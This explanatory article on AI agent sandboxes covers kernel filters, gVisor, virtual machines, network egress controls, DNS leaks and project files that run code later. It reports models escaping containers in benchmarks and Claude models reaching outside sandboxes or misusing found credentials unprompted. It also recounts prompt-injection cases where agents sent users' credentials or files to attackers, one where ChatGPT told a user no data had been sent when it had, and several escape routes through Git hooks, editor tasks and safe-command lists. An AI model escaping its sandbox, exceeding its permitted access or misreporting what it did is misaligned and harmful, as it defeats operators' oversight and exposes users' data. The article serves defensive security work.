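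These checks are short and rarely slow a program noticeably. They also work without administrator rights, so they are convenient on a laptop. But the host's kernel still carries out every system call they let through, and an agent allowed to install any software needs a long list of permitted calls.

The default settings matter as much as the mechanism. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap, a namespace-based tool, on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac. The sandbox lets code write only inside the project folder and blocks network access, and it reduced permission requests by 84%. It also lets code read files by default, so the script could read Ana's passwords, and the network restriction would have to keep them on the machine.

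### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts another program between the script and the host's kernel. This program, the Sentry, does much of a kernel's work itself. It keeps its own records of processes and open files and has its own networking code. When the script tries to open the password file, gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry looks among the files that the operator has supplied. The script's request never reaches the host's kernel.

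The Sentry still needs the host for memory, storage and network traffic, but it makes only a limited set of system calls, and a seccomp filter blocks the rest. An attacker would usually have to find a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors found in kernels written in C.

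gVisor's extra work on each system call makes some programs much slower. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening a file took 216 times as long, though Google has since reworked gVisor's file handling. A long calculation makes few system calls and hardly slows down, while a build that opens thousands of files may become much slower. Some software also fails because the Sentry doesn't support every Linux feature.

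Anthropic runs code from its claude.ai chat service in gVisor containers. It reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, and that its most serious failure was in software it had written to go around them.

### Virtual machines

In a virtual machine, the script's call goes to the machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. The guest kernel looks on a virtual disk, where Ana's home folder doesn't exist. Processor features prevent the guest from accessing the host's memory. To read from a disk or use the network, the guest kernel sends a request to a simulated device, and a program on the host carries it out.

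An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break the hypervisor or one of the simulated devices. A flaw found in 2015 in the simulated floppy drive of QEMU, a program for running virtual machines, made this possible on many hosts, even though hardly anyone still used floppy disks. Firecracker, which Amazon released in 2018 and uses for its Lambda service, reduces this risk by simulating only a handful of devices. In a 2020 paper on its design, Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker machine started in about 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory, not counting the guest's own.

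The guest and host still share the physical processor, which can leak information through its caches. They also share whatever the operator connects to the guest, such as a folder, a network or a login.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) summarises advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC warns that standard containers are generally not a strong security boundary by themselves. It recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and privileges that the code doesn't need. According to the paper, the largest cloud providers typically use small virtual machines or gVisor, while many open-source agents and developer tools still use ordinary Docker containers because they are fast and compatible.

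A sandbox can be strong in one respect and weak in another. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the head of Coder, a company that sells development environments, describes a March 2026 scheme that scores seven layers separately. These include isolation from the host, access to files and handling of credentials. The strength scale runs from 0 to 4. A limit that a program can ignore scores 1, namespaces, seccomp and Landlock score 3, and separation built into the structure of the system scores 4. A virtual machine with a carelessly shared folder could therefore score well on isolation and badly on files.

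### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Many escapes need no flaw in the kernel. In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model searched the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the program that managed containers on the test machine. It used that program to start a container and read the protected file.

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how often models can escape when asked to. They presented it at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each attempt follows the same steps:

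1. The test software starts a virtual machine and saves a short secret in a file there. Inside the virtual machine, it starts a container with a known weakness.
2. The model gets a terminal in the container, usually with root access. It has an internet connection but no search tool.
3. The prompt explains that the model is in a container and must read the secret file outside. It doesn't reveal the weakness.
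4. The attempt succeeds if the model submits the correct secret before it uses up its allowance of *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write.

A model that escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't harm the real host.

Each of the 18 tasks has a documented weakness and a solution that the researchers checked. Four involve Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the software that runs containers or that software's settings, and six involve the kernel or its settings. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how hard they would be for a security professional. Level 1 covers obvious misconfigurations that would take less than ten minutes, such as a container that can write to one of the host's system folders. Level 5 covers complex flaws that would take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks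 independently and mostly came within one point.

The prompt presents the exercise as authorised work for a security company, so the benchmark measures whether a model can escape but provides little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

While building the benchmark, the researchers discovered that models had found four unplanned escape routes. Two used default login details on the virtual machine, and two used old kernel flaws other than the intended one. The researchers closed these routes, but even as security specialists they had left them open in an environment built to study escapes.

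### The original results

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded every time at levels 1 and 2, and 40% of the time at level 3. The researchers reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of its attempts and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

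The easy tasks may be the most relevant to everyday use, because their misconfigurations also occur in developer tools and hastily built prototypes. One task exposed the host's container-management program, much as in the o1 exercise. Of the 13 models in the full results, which include later additions, 12 escaped in every attempt at this task, and the other escaped in three of five.

GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts, a much lower rate than the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skill as an agent, but its tendency to stop early or refuse probably explains part of the difference, so the low score doesn't mean that the model lacks the skill. GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts included some kind of refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation.

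The researchers also tested prompts that named the weakness. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's final results. Finding the weakness seems to have been a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5.

Larger token allowances also raised success rates, with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same number of percentage points. An operator who tests a sandbox with a small allowance could therefore conclude that it is safe when a longer attempt would break it.

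### Newer models with more tokens

Newer models appeared within two months, and the researchers updated their paper. They gave these models 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original allowance.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
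| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model could solve the hardest tasks. In the updated results, all four newer models solved at least one task at level 5. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once.

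Some of the improvement comes from the larger allowance, since the researchers didn't test Opus 4.5 with 100 million tokens. The paper also gives three overall results for Opus 4.5, which appear to count different things:

- 49% matches 44 successes in the 90 planned attempts.
- 52% matches the same 44 successes in the 84 attempts that the full results seem to include.
- 56% matches the 10 of 18 tasks that the model solved at least once.

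Mythos Preview's 100% is also the share of tasks it solved at least once. Success therefore rose from 56% to 100% of tasks, or from 52% to 84% of attempts. The full results include two successes for Opus 4.5 on a level 5 task, which conflicts with the zero reported in the main text.

Only Mythos Preview solved anything at level 4, although every newer model did better at level 5 than at level 4. Level 4 has just two tasks, both involving Kubernetes, so this may reflect those tasks more than difficulty in general. Ratings based on human experts don't reliably predict which tasks will be hard for a model.

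Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox stopped responding. The model had usually broken it early on while trying to exploit the weakness. Marchand and colleagues counted these crashes as failures because a crash in a real system would end the attempt and attract attention. They can't tell how many of the 14 would otherwise have succeeded, so the 84% success rate may understate the model's skill.

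A crash can be serious in its own right. The researchers found 75 crashes among the newer models, and in 18 of them the whole virtual machine stopped responding. On a server that runs many customers' containers on one kernel, such a crash would interrupt every container.

### How much repeated attempts help

If a model has a 40% chance of escaping on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of escaping at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

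The same calculation doesn't work for GPT-5's 40% success rate at level 3, because that figure averages seven tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5 succeeded in 14 of its 15 attempts at three of the tasks and never solved the other four. Allowing five attempts per task therefore raised its success rate only to 43%, or three of the seven tasks.

The calculation makes more sense for one task at a time. Mythos Preview solved one of the Kubernetes tasks in two out of five attempts. If its true success rate is 40% and each attempt is independent, it would have about a 92% chance of escaping at least once in five new attempts. But five attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 12% to 77%, so the chance of at least one escape in five attempts could be between 47% and nearly 100%.

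An operator therefore can't rely on a weakness being hard to exploit if the model occasionally succeeds. Many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them or to spend the same total on one longer attempt. Repetition won't help if the model has no way to exploit the weakness, although a better model or a larger budget might.

### What the benchmark doesn't measure

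Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a weakness. The chance of an escape in practice also depends on how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses, which the benchmark wasn't designed to measure. If a company copies the same faulty settings to a thousand containers, all of them will be vulnerable, while a company with sound settings and current patches may have none of the weaknesses in the benchmark.

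Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, another benchmark, includes one container with default settings and no planted weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from it but escaped from five of seven misconfigured containers, with hints in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, also escaped from five of the seven, taking less than two minutes each time. These results suggest that careful configuration helps, but one older model's failure to escape the default container is weak evidence about current models.

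AISI notes that every successful escape in its original tests used a weakness that was already public. Some of the kernel flaws date from 2016 and 2017, so descriptions of them were probably in the models' training data. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find a zero-day, which OpenAI's models did in the July 2026 intrusion that reached Hugging Face.

Marchand and colleagues also excluded attacks on hypervisors and attacks that exploit the physical processor. Mythos Preview's perfect record on the 18 tasks is therefore evidence only about containers, not the virtual machines around them. The tests also had no intrusion detection and did not require the models to avoid detection. In a monitored system, an alert might stop an attempt that succeeded here. However, the researchers used a simple harness without web search or long-term memory, and a better-equipped agent might do more.

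### Whether a model tries to leave

A model that can escape its sandbox doesn't necessarily try. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, studied this by giving Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful for the task, such as a credential, just outside. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, ranging from light separation to full virtual machines. The prompts pressure the model to finish but never permit it to leave the sandbox, and some tasks are impossible without leaving.

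Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) gives much higher rates of such use for two earlier models, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

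Anthropic warns that these rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in real use, because the scenarios are unusually tempting and the weaknesses are easy to find. The models also often suspected they were being tested. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 67% of scenarios, and Anthropic can't tell whether this made it more cautious.

The models reached outside the sandbox far less often, in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, when the prompt described the sandbox and set out six rules, including one against using credentials unrelated to the task. Giving them a tool to report flaws in the sandbox also helped. Both measures are easy to add and should prevent many accidental escapes. However, they depend on the model's compliance, so they offer much less protection if a prompt injection has changed its goal.

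### Testing the sandbox instead of the model

An operator usually wants to know whether a particular sandbox is secure, whichever model will run in it. SandboxEval tests this with programs that try forbidden actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) explains that SandboxEval tests an open-source framework for AI safety evaluations, checking whether model-written code running there could leak data, change files without permission or make unwanted network connections.

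Operators can easily repeat fixed tests after every change to the settings, and the results don't depend on a model's skill or willingness. But these tests can only find problems that somebody thought to include, and the default logins in SandboxEscapeBench show how easily specialists can miss one. Fixed tests work best alongside attacks by a model, which operators can run by putting their own container settings into SandboxBench. Such an attack may reveal something unexpected, although a failed one could just mean that the model wasn't good enough.

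### The Claude Cowork finding

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for office work, shows how a virtual machine can fail without a flaw in its hypervisor. Anthropic chose a virtual machine because many of Cowork's users can't judge whether a terminal command is safe. On a Mac, the virtual machine ran on Apple's virtualisation software and had its own Linux kernel. Anthropic wrote that the virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder.

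The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports findings that researchers at the company Accomplish AI published on 23 July 2026. After the researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, the agent could read and write files across the Mac, including login keys and cloud credentials. No permission request appeared.

The escape depended on two weaknesses. A flaw in the guest's Linux kernel let an ordinary account become root inside it. The virtual machine also had a writable connection to the Mac's files that only the guest's root account was supposed to use. Once the agent had root access, it could reach any file the Mac's user could.

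None of the reports mentions a flaw in the hypervisor. It kept the guest out of the host's memory, but Cowork's configuration let root in the guest reach the host's files. Only the guest kernel kept ordinary accounts from doing the same, so a single flaw in that kernel was enough to get out. For access to files, the virtual machine was therefore little stronger than a container.

Anthropic understood the general risk, since its description of Cowork distinguishes limits enforced outside the guest kernel, which would still hold if an attacker gained root access, from limits enforced inside it. Sharing only the user's chosen folder with the virtual machine would have enforced the file restriction outside the guest kernel, because an attacker with root access there could not have opened the user's other files.

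SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls the kernel flaw a zero-day, but also reports that Linux developers had fixed it in mid-June, more than a month before the researchers published. By then, it was a known flaw in an unpatched system, much like the flaws in SandboxEscapeBench.

According to The Next Web, which cites *The Hacker News*, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran code in the cloud by default, which keeps an escape away from the user's Mac. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Those who still run Cowork locally remain at risk unless they tighten its settings. The researchers recommend, among other steps, limiting which files the virtual machine shares. A patched kernel would stop this attack, but another flaw that gives root access could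 have the same result as long as the broad connection to the Mac's files remains.

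## Network limits and the services left reachable

Code that never leaves its virtual machine can still do serious harm over the network. An attacker stealing data must send it out of the sandbox, and usually must also send in instructions or extra programs. Restricting outbound connections (egress) can stop both, because the instructions and programs normally arrive as replies to connections the sandbox opened.

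In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic's checks on the model had nothing unusual to detect. A rule blocking unknown destinations would have stopped the transfer whatever the model did.

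Stronger isolation of the machine would not have helped. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, written for Red Hat, Geiger (2026) explains that NVIDIA's OpenShell filters network traffic but can't stop an attack on the kernel, while Red Hat's sandboxed containers protect the kernel but don't filter traffic. An open connection also puts other people at risk, because code inside a sound virtual machine can still scan a company's internal network or attack systems elsewhere on the internet (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*).

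### Where a network control can act

Suppose a script in a sandbox requests a report from `files.example.com`. The request takes four steps:

1. The script looks up the site's numeric address through DNS, the system that translates names into addresses.
2. It opens a connection to that address.
3. It sets up encryption. At this point it normally declares the name of the site it wants, in plain text.
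4. It sends the request itself, including any data, in encrypted form.

The simplest control is to give the sandbox no network at all, so a script can't even look up a site's address. An address filter instead blocks connections to particular IP addresses, but many sites share addresses or change them often. An allowlist of domains, such as `example.com`, works better for these sites, and a filter can check it both when the script looks up a domain and when it declares the domain name while connecting. A filtering proxy, a program that relays traffic between the sandbox and the outside, can also decrypt and inspect requests. It could then permit downloads from a site but refuse uploads.

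Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, offers most of these controls in Vercel Sandbox, which runs code in small virtual machines. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a new sandbox can reach the whole public internet by default. Developers can block all traffic, including name lookups, or list the domains and address ranges that code may contact. The two lists work independently, so code can reach any address in a permitted range regardless of the domain list.

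### Limits that code can ignore

Many programs look for a proxy's address in their settings and send their web traffic there, but nothing forces them to. A program that opens its own connection bypasses the proxy and its allowlist. An ordinary library may do this by accident because it doesn't support the proxy setting.

An enforced limit doesn't depend on the program's cooperation. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the virtual machine, so code with root access inside the machine can't turn it off. Linux redirects outgoing connections and DNS lookups through the firewall.

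The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, the March 2026 scheme that scores seven layers of a sandbox, makes this distinction part of its 0 to 4 strength scale. SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the project's text, gives these scores for the network layer:

| Network control | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | Code can contact anything |
| Proxy setting | 1 | Code can ignore it |
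| Proxy that receives all traffic by redirection | 2 | Code can't avoid it, but the operator can reconfigure it |
| Filter in the kernel or hypervisor | 3 | Nobody can loosen it during the session |
| No network device | 4 | Code has nothing to connect with |

A control scores at most 1 if it has a built-in way for code to get around it. The same scale applies to the other layers. Containers that rely on namespaces score 2 for isolation, and score 3 only if they add a mechanism such as seccomp or Landlock.

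georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* scores 26 products. It says the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security. E2B, a hosted service that uses Firecracker, scores 4 for isolation, 2 for network limits and 1 for credentials. Claude Code on a user's own machine scores 3, 3 and 1 on the same measures. TechRadar notes that the taxonomy counts a product as addressing data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Both products fail that test because code inside them can read credentials.

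These scores are provisional because version 1.0 has not yet had community review and nearly all the product scores come from documentation rather than tests. A strength score measures how hard a control is to bypass, not what the permitted destinations can do, so a kernel filter scores 3 even if it permits a badly chosen server.

### Working out a sandbox's reach

The *reach* of a sandbox is everything that code inside it could contact, whether directly or through another service. To work it out:

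1. Start with the permitted destinations.
2. For each of these that the code could compromise, add everything that the service can contact.
3. Do the same for each addition, and stop when nothing new appears.

A service counts as compromisable here if the code could take it over or make it send requests on the code's behalf.

Consider a sandbox that can contact only a package proxy, a server that downloads software packages and passes them on. Its allowlist has one entry, but its reach depends on the proxy's own connections:

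| Round | Proxy with open internet access | Proxy limited to two package registries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The proxy | The proxy |
| First | Every public site | The two registries |
| Second | Private systems behind any vulnerable public server | Nothing new, if the registries are secure |

OpenAI had the arrangement in the middle column in July 2026, when its models found unknown flaws in a package proxy and reached the internet through it. TechRadar estimates that OpenAI's network boundary would score 2. A stronger filter in front of the same proxy would not have reduced what the models could reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains that operators overlook this because they usually judge each allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it and don't consider what the service itself can contact.

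Deciding which services are compromisable is the hard part, because operators cannot list undiscovered flaws. If an operator assumes that every service is compromisable, then permitting a single public website that can contact other sites puts the whole internet within reach. This is a worst case, with no estimate of how likely it is. This worst case is most useful for internal services, because the operator can also restrict their outgoing connections. GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as though it faced the public internet.

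### Permitted sites that accept uploads

An attacker can send stolen files to a permitted site without compromising it if the site stores files for anyone with an account. Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. Outside researchers showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

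Anthropic concluded that allowing access to a domain allows the use of every function available there, including uploads. It added a proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's API and rejects any that don't carry the session's token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Like Cowork's file limits, it may therefore fail if code gains root access to the virtual machine.

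Limiting which programs can contact each permitted site doesn't solve the problem either. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, had this kind of rule. Lasso, an AI security company, examined an early test version and found that the default settings let `git` and `gh` contact GitHub. Both programs can send data there as part of their normal work. Underhill (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, reported in May that Lasso had demonstrated several ways to steal data through trusted tools and approved connections.

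### Name lookups that carry data

Some sandboxes block every connection but still answer name lookups. When a program looks up a name, the DNS server may pass the query on to a server run by the domain's owner. If the owner is an attacker, the name can contain a short piece of stolen data and the reply can contain part of a command, even though the sandbox never connects to the attacker's server. The channel is slow, but fast enough to steal a password or access key.

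Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this flaw in the container where ChatGPT runs Python. OpenAI had blocked code in the container from opening internet connections, kept web searches from carrying out sensitive chat content, and required custom assistants to ask users before sending data to outside services, but lookups still worked. The researchers built a custom "doctor" assistant that read a patient's test results and sent the patient's name and the model's medical assessment to their server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. The researchers could also run commands in the container with no sign of this in the conversation. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

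Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took much longer to fix a similar flaw in AgentCore Code Interpreter, its service for running agents' code. AWS had advertised the service's "Sandbox" mode as complete isolation. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives the dates:

- **1 September 2025:** BeyondTrust, a security company, reported that lookups could carry data out.
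- **1 November:** AWS deployed a fix, which it had withdrawn by 17 November.
- **23 December:** AWS decided not to fix the flaw and to change its documentation instead.
- **16 March 2026:** BeyondTrust published its findings.
- **15 April:** AWS closed the channel.

AWS said that code needed DNS lookups to use S3, its storage service. It told customers who wanted complete isolation to choose a different mode, in which they control the network. In April 2026, Gebala reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that lookups could still leak data from that mode unless the customer added a DNS firewall, which blocks lookups of unapproved names.

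Vercel documents a similar pitfall in its own product. If a policy permits some address ranges but no domains, code can look up any domain name, even when all the permitted addresses are on a private network. Developers can prevent this by adding domain rules, which also restrict lookups, or by blocking all traffic.

### Filters that rely on declared names

A filter that doesn't decrypt traffic can't detect which site a request is actually for. For ordinary permitted domains, Vercel's firewall checks the name that the connection declares in plain text, then passes the encrypted traffic through. Code could declare a permitted name and request a different site inside the encrypted traffic. This works only if the same servers handle both sites and accept the mismatch, which many providers reject.

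Vercel acknowledges the gap and recommends permitting specific hostnames whose servers host nothing else. Developers can also add a rule that makes the firewall decrypt requests to a domain and replace the hostname inside each request with the permitted one. Cloudflare (2026) uses a proxy outside its sandboxes that can also read encrypted requests, and developers can change the proxy's list of permitted sites while the code is running.

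A proxy that adds credentials to requests, as the supervisor in Code Mode does, must send each key only to the right place. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a failure in Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in small virtual machines. A change to a third-party add-on could make the proxy send a key to a destination the developer hadn't approved. The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, until Docker released version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

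In October 2026, the security start-up AIR announced a way to leak data from Vercel Sandbox without the sandbox contacting an unapproved server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the leak used digital certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. Code in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data. The firewall treated the traffic as an ordinary permitted connection.

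AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel had asked for time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

Nobody had taken over the approved server in AIR's demonstration. It was still compromisable in terms of reach, because it made a request on someone else's behalf as part of its normal work. An operator who looks only for servers with known break-in flaws would miss it.

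### Working without an open connection

Removing the network closes all of these channels but also prevents much of the work agents do. An agent without a connection can't download a project, install a package, read current documentation or query a database. The model in Cheng and colleagues' chemistry task, for example, couldn't have installed the software it needed.

One remedy is to fetch packages first and then cut the connection. Vercel gives the example of a sandbox that starts with full internet access, installs its dependencies and loses access before any untrusted code runs. Once the user approves, the connection reopens to send the results, then closes again. But installing a package can run code from that package, so private files should enter the sandbox only after the connection has first closed. The method also requires someone to know in advance which packages the task will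 need.

A read-only mirror is more flexible. The operator keeps copies of packages and documentation on an internal server, and the sandbox can download from it but not upload. A separate machine updates the copies, so the mirror needs no outgoing connection. If the mirror can't open connections to the updating machine or any other system, code in the sandbox that took over the mirror would gain no route to the internet. The operator has to keep the copies current, because an outdated mirror will supply packages with known flaws.

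Operators who can't copy every package in advance can use a proxy that fetches packages on request, but they need to restrict the proxy as carefully as the sandbox. GitLab recommends limiting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves and blocking functions that downloads never use, such as administration and renewing access tokens. Since public registries also accept uploads, the proxy should forward only download requests.

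Even a download request can leak data, because the code chooses some of its text. If a script asks for a package that doesn't exist, the proxy may forward the made-up name, including any data in it, to a public registry. An attacker can use this only if they can see the registry's records or control a server that receives the request. GitLab suggests raising an alert when a sandbox requests many missing packages in a row, keeps connections open for a long time or sends out large amounts of data. Ordinary package downloads are short and repetitive, so these signs should stand out.

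## Files an agent writes that trusted programs later run

A coding agent can get code out of a sandbox, even one with no network access, through the project files it edits. The agent must be able to change these files to do its work, and the user's own programs open them afterwards. Some of these programs run instructions they find in certain files. A code editor may start a task when someone opens the project, and Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, can run a script whenever someone saves a new version. If the agent wrote the task or script, it runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions, even though the sandbox enforced all its rules.

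### A spelling check, step by step

In Git, a *commit* is a saved version of a project, and a *hook* is a script that runs automatically at events such as a commit. Suppose Ana asks an agent to check her project's spelling before every commit. The agent's sandbox lets it write anywhere in the project folder and nowhere else.

1. The agent writes a short spell-checking script and saves it among the project's hooks. The sandbox allows this because the hooks are inside the project folder. The script hasn't run yet.
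2. The agent reports that it has finished, and its sandbox shuts down.
3. An hour later, Ana makes a commit from her own terminal. Git finds the script and starts it.
4. The script runs under Ana's account, outside any sandbox. It reads the project's text, lists two spelling mistakes and stops.

In the last step, the script could also have opened Ana's passwords or contacted any website. Ana knows about this hook because she asked for it, but a prompt injection could make the agent write one she never asked for. She might not notice it, since hooks don't appear in the list of changes that developers normally check, according to a warning from Docker.

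Docker Workshop's *Reviewing Agent Changes* lists other project files that can start code:

| File in the project | When its code runs |
|---|---|
| Git hooks | At a commit, an upload or another Git action |
| Editor tasks | When someone opens the project |
| Build files | When someone builds or installs the software |
| Workflow files for GitHub | At every upload to GitHub |

Files that trusted programs later run are a normal part of programming. Developers used to assume that a colleague had written them and somebody had reviewed them, but agents can now write them in seconds.

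### Pillar Security's seven findings

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) published seven findings about coding agents in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* on 20 July. The findings cover Codex, Gemini CLI, and two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that tracks what agents write and which programs then run it.

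| Product | What let code run outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's own copy of Python | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git settings in an unexpected folder | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | An editor task | Downgraded |
| Codex | A Git command on the safe list | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 only |
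| Antigravity | A denylist with gaps | Downgraded |

Cohen and colleagues group the causes into four failure modes: denylists that can't keep up with the operating system, project settings that are actually code, allowlists that approve commands by name, and privileged services that run outside the sandbox. The Cursor-only flaws and the Antigravity task all involve project files that a trusted program ran later. The Codex flaw ended the same way but began with a command that should not have run unsupervised.

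### Four project files that editors ran

Cursor can read settings written for Claude Code, including hooks that run a command when the agent finishes its turn. Cohen (2026) found in *The hook was already in the workspace* that the agent could write these settings itself. When its turn ended, Cursor ran the command on the user's machine without asking. Cohen attributes the flaw to Cursor's support for another product's settings, which did not get the same protection as ordinary commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) confirms the flaw and its fix, and rates the severity at 8.5.

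Many Python projects contain a *virtual environment*, a folder with its own copy of Python and its own libraries. An extension bundled with Cursor looks for these environments and runs each copy of Python to check its version. The sandbox let the agent replace that copy with another program, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox. Forbidding changes to folders with the usual names would not have prevented this. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* that the extension recognises an environment by the files inside it, whatever the folder's name.

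Lisichkin's logs show this escape working on 16 February 2026, and Cursor fixed it on 14 July. Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) points out that companies that keep Cursor at one version could wrongly think they have the fix. The fix is in 3.1.2, an update to an older release line, and a check for that version or higher would pass 3.11, which came out four days before the fix. The flaw had no CVE number until August, when NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) appeared, so companies that follow only the CVE register would have missed the fix.

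Git's settings can name programs for Git to run, so Cursor's sandbox stopped the agent from changing the settings file in its usual folder, `.git`. But Git can also use a folder with another name. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, used this to create a repository (a project with its Git history) that the rule didn't cover. Cursor's Git extension found the repository, checked it for changes and ran the program named in its settings. Cursor had already fixed one escape through Git settings in version 2.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026).

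The attack on Antigravity had the longest delay. Google built the editor on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which can run a task whenever someone opens a project. Antigravity blocked the agent from changing several sensitive settings files but not the one that defines tasks. In Lisichkin's *A time bomb in .vscode* (2026), the agent writes a task and asks the user to restart the editor. The task doesn't run until the user reopens the project, and it runs with the user's permissions, even in Antigravity's stricter Secure Mode.

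An attacker doesn't always need an agent to write the file that a trusted program runs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) reports that Cursor 3.2.16 for Windows would run a program planted in a project folder if the program had the same name as Git's. A developer only had to download and open the project for this to happen.

### The Codex safe-command flaw

Codex kept a list of commands that ran without approval and outside the sandbox, because OpenAI assumed they were harmless. One was `git show`, which normally displays a commit but can also write to a file. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, found that an injected instruction could make Codex use it to change Git's settings. Git would then run a program chosen by the attacker the next time the user asked it to display recent changes. A sandbox rule protecting the settings file could not have stopped the change, because commands on the list ran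 outside the sandbox. Chen and Lin, Li, and the *Bad Vibes* talk describe the wider problem with such command filters.

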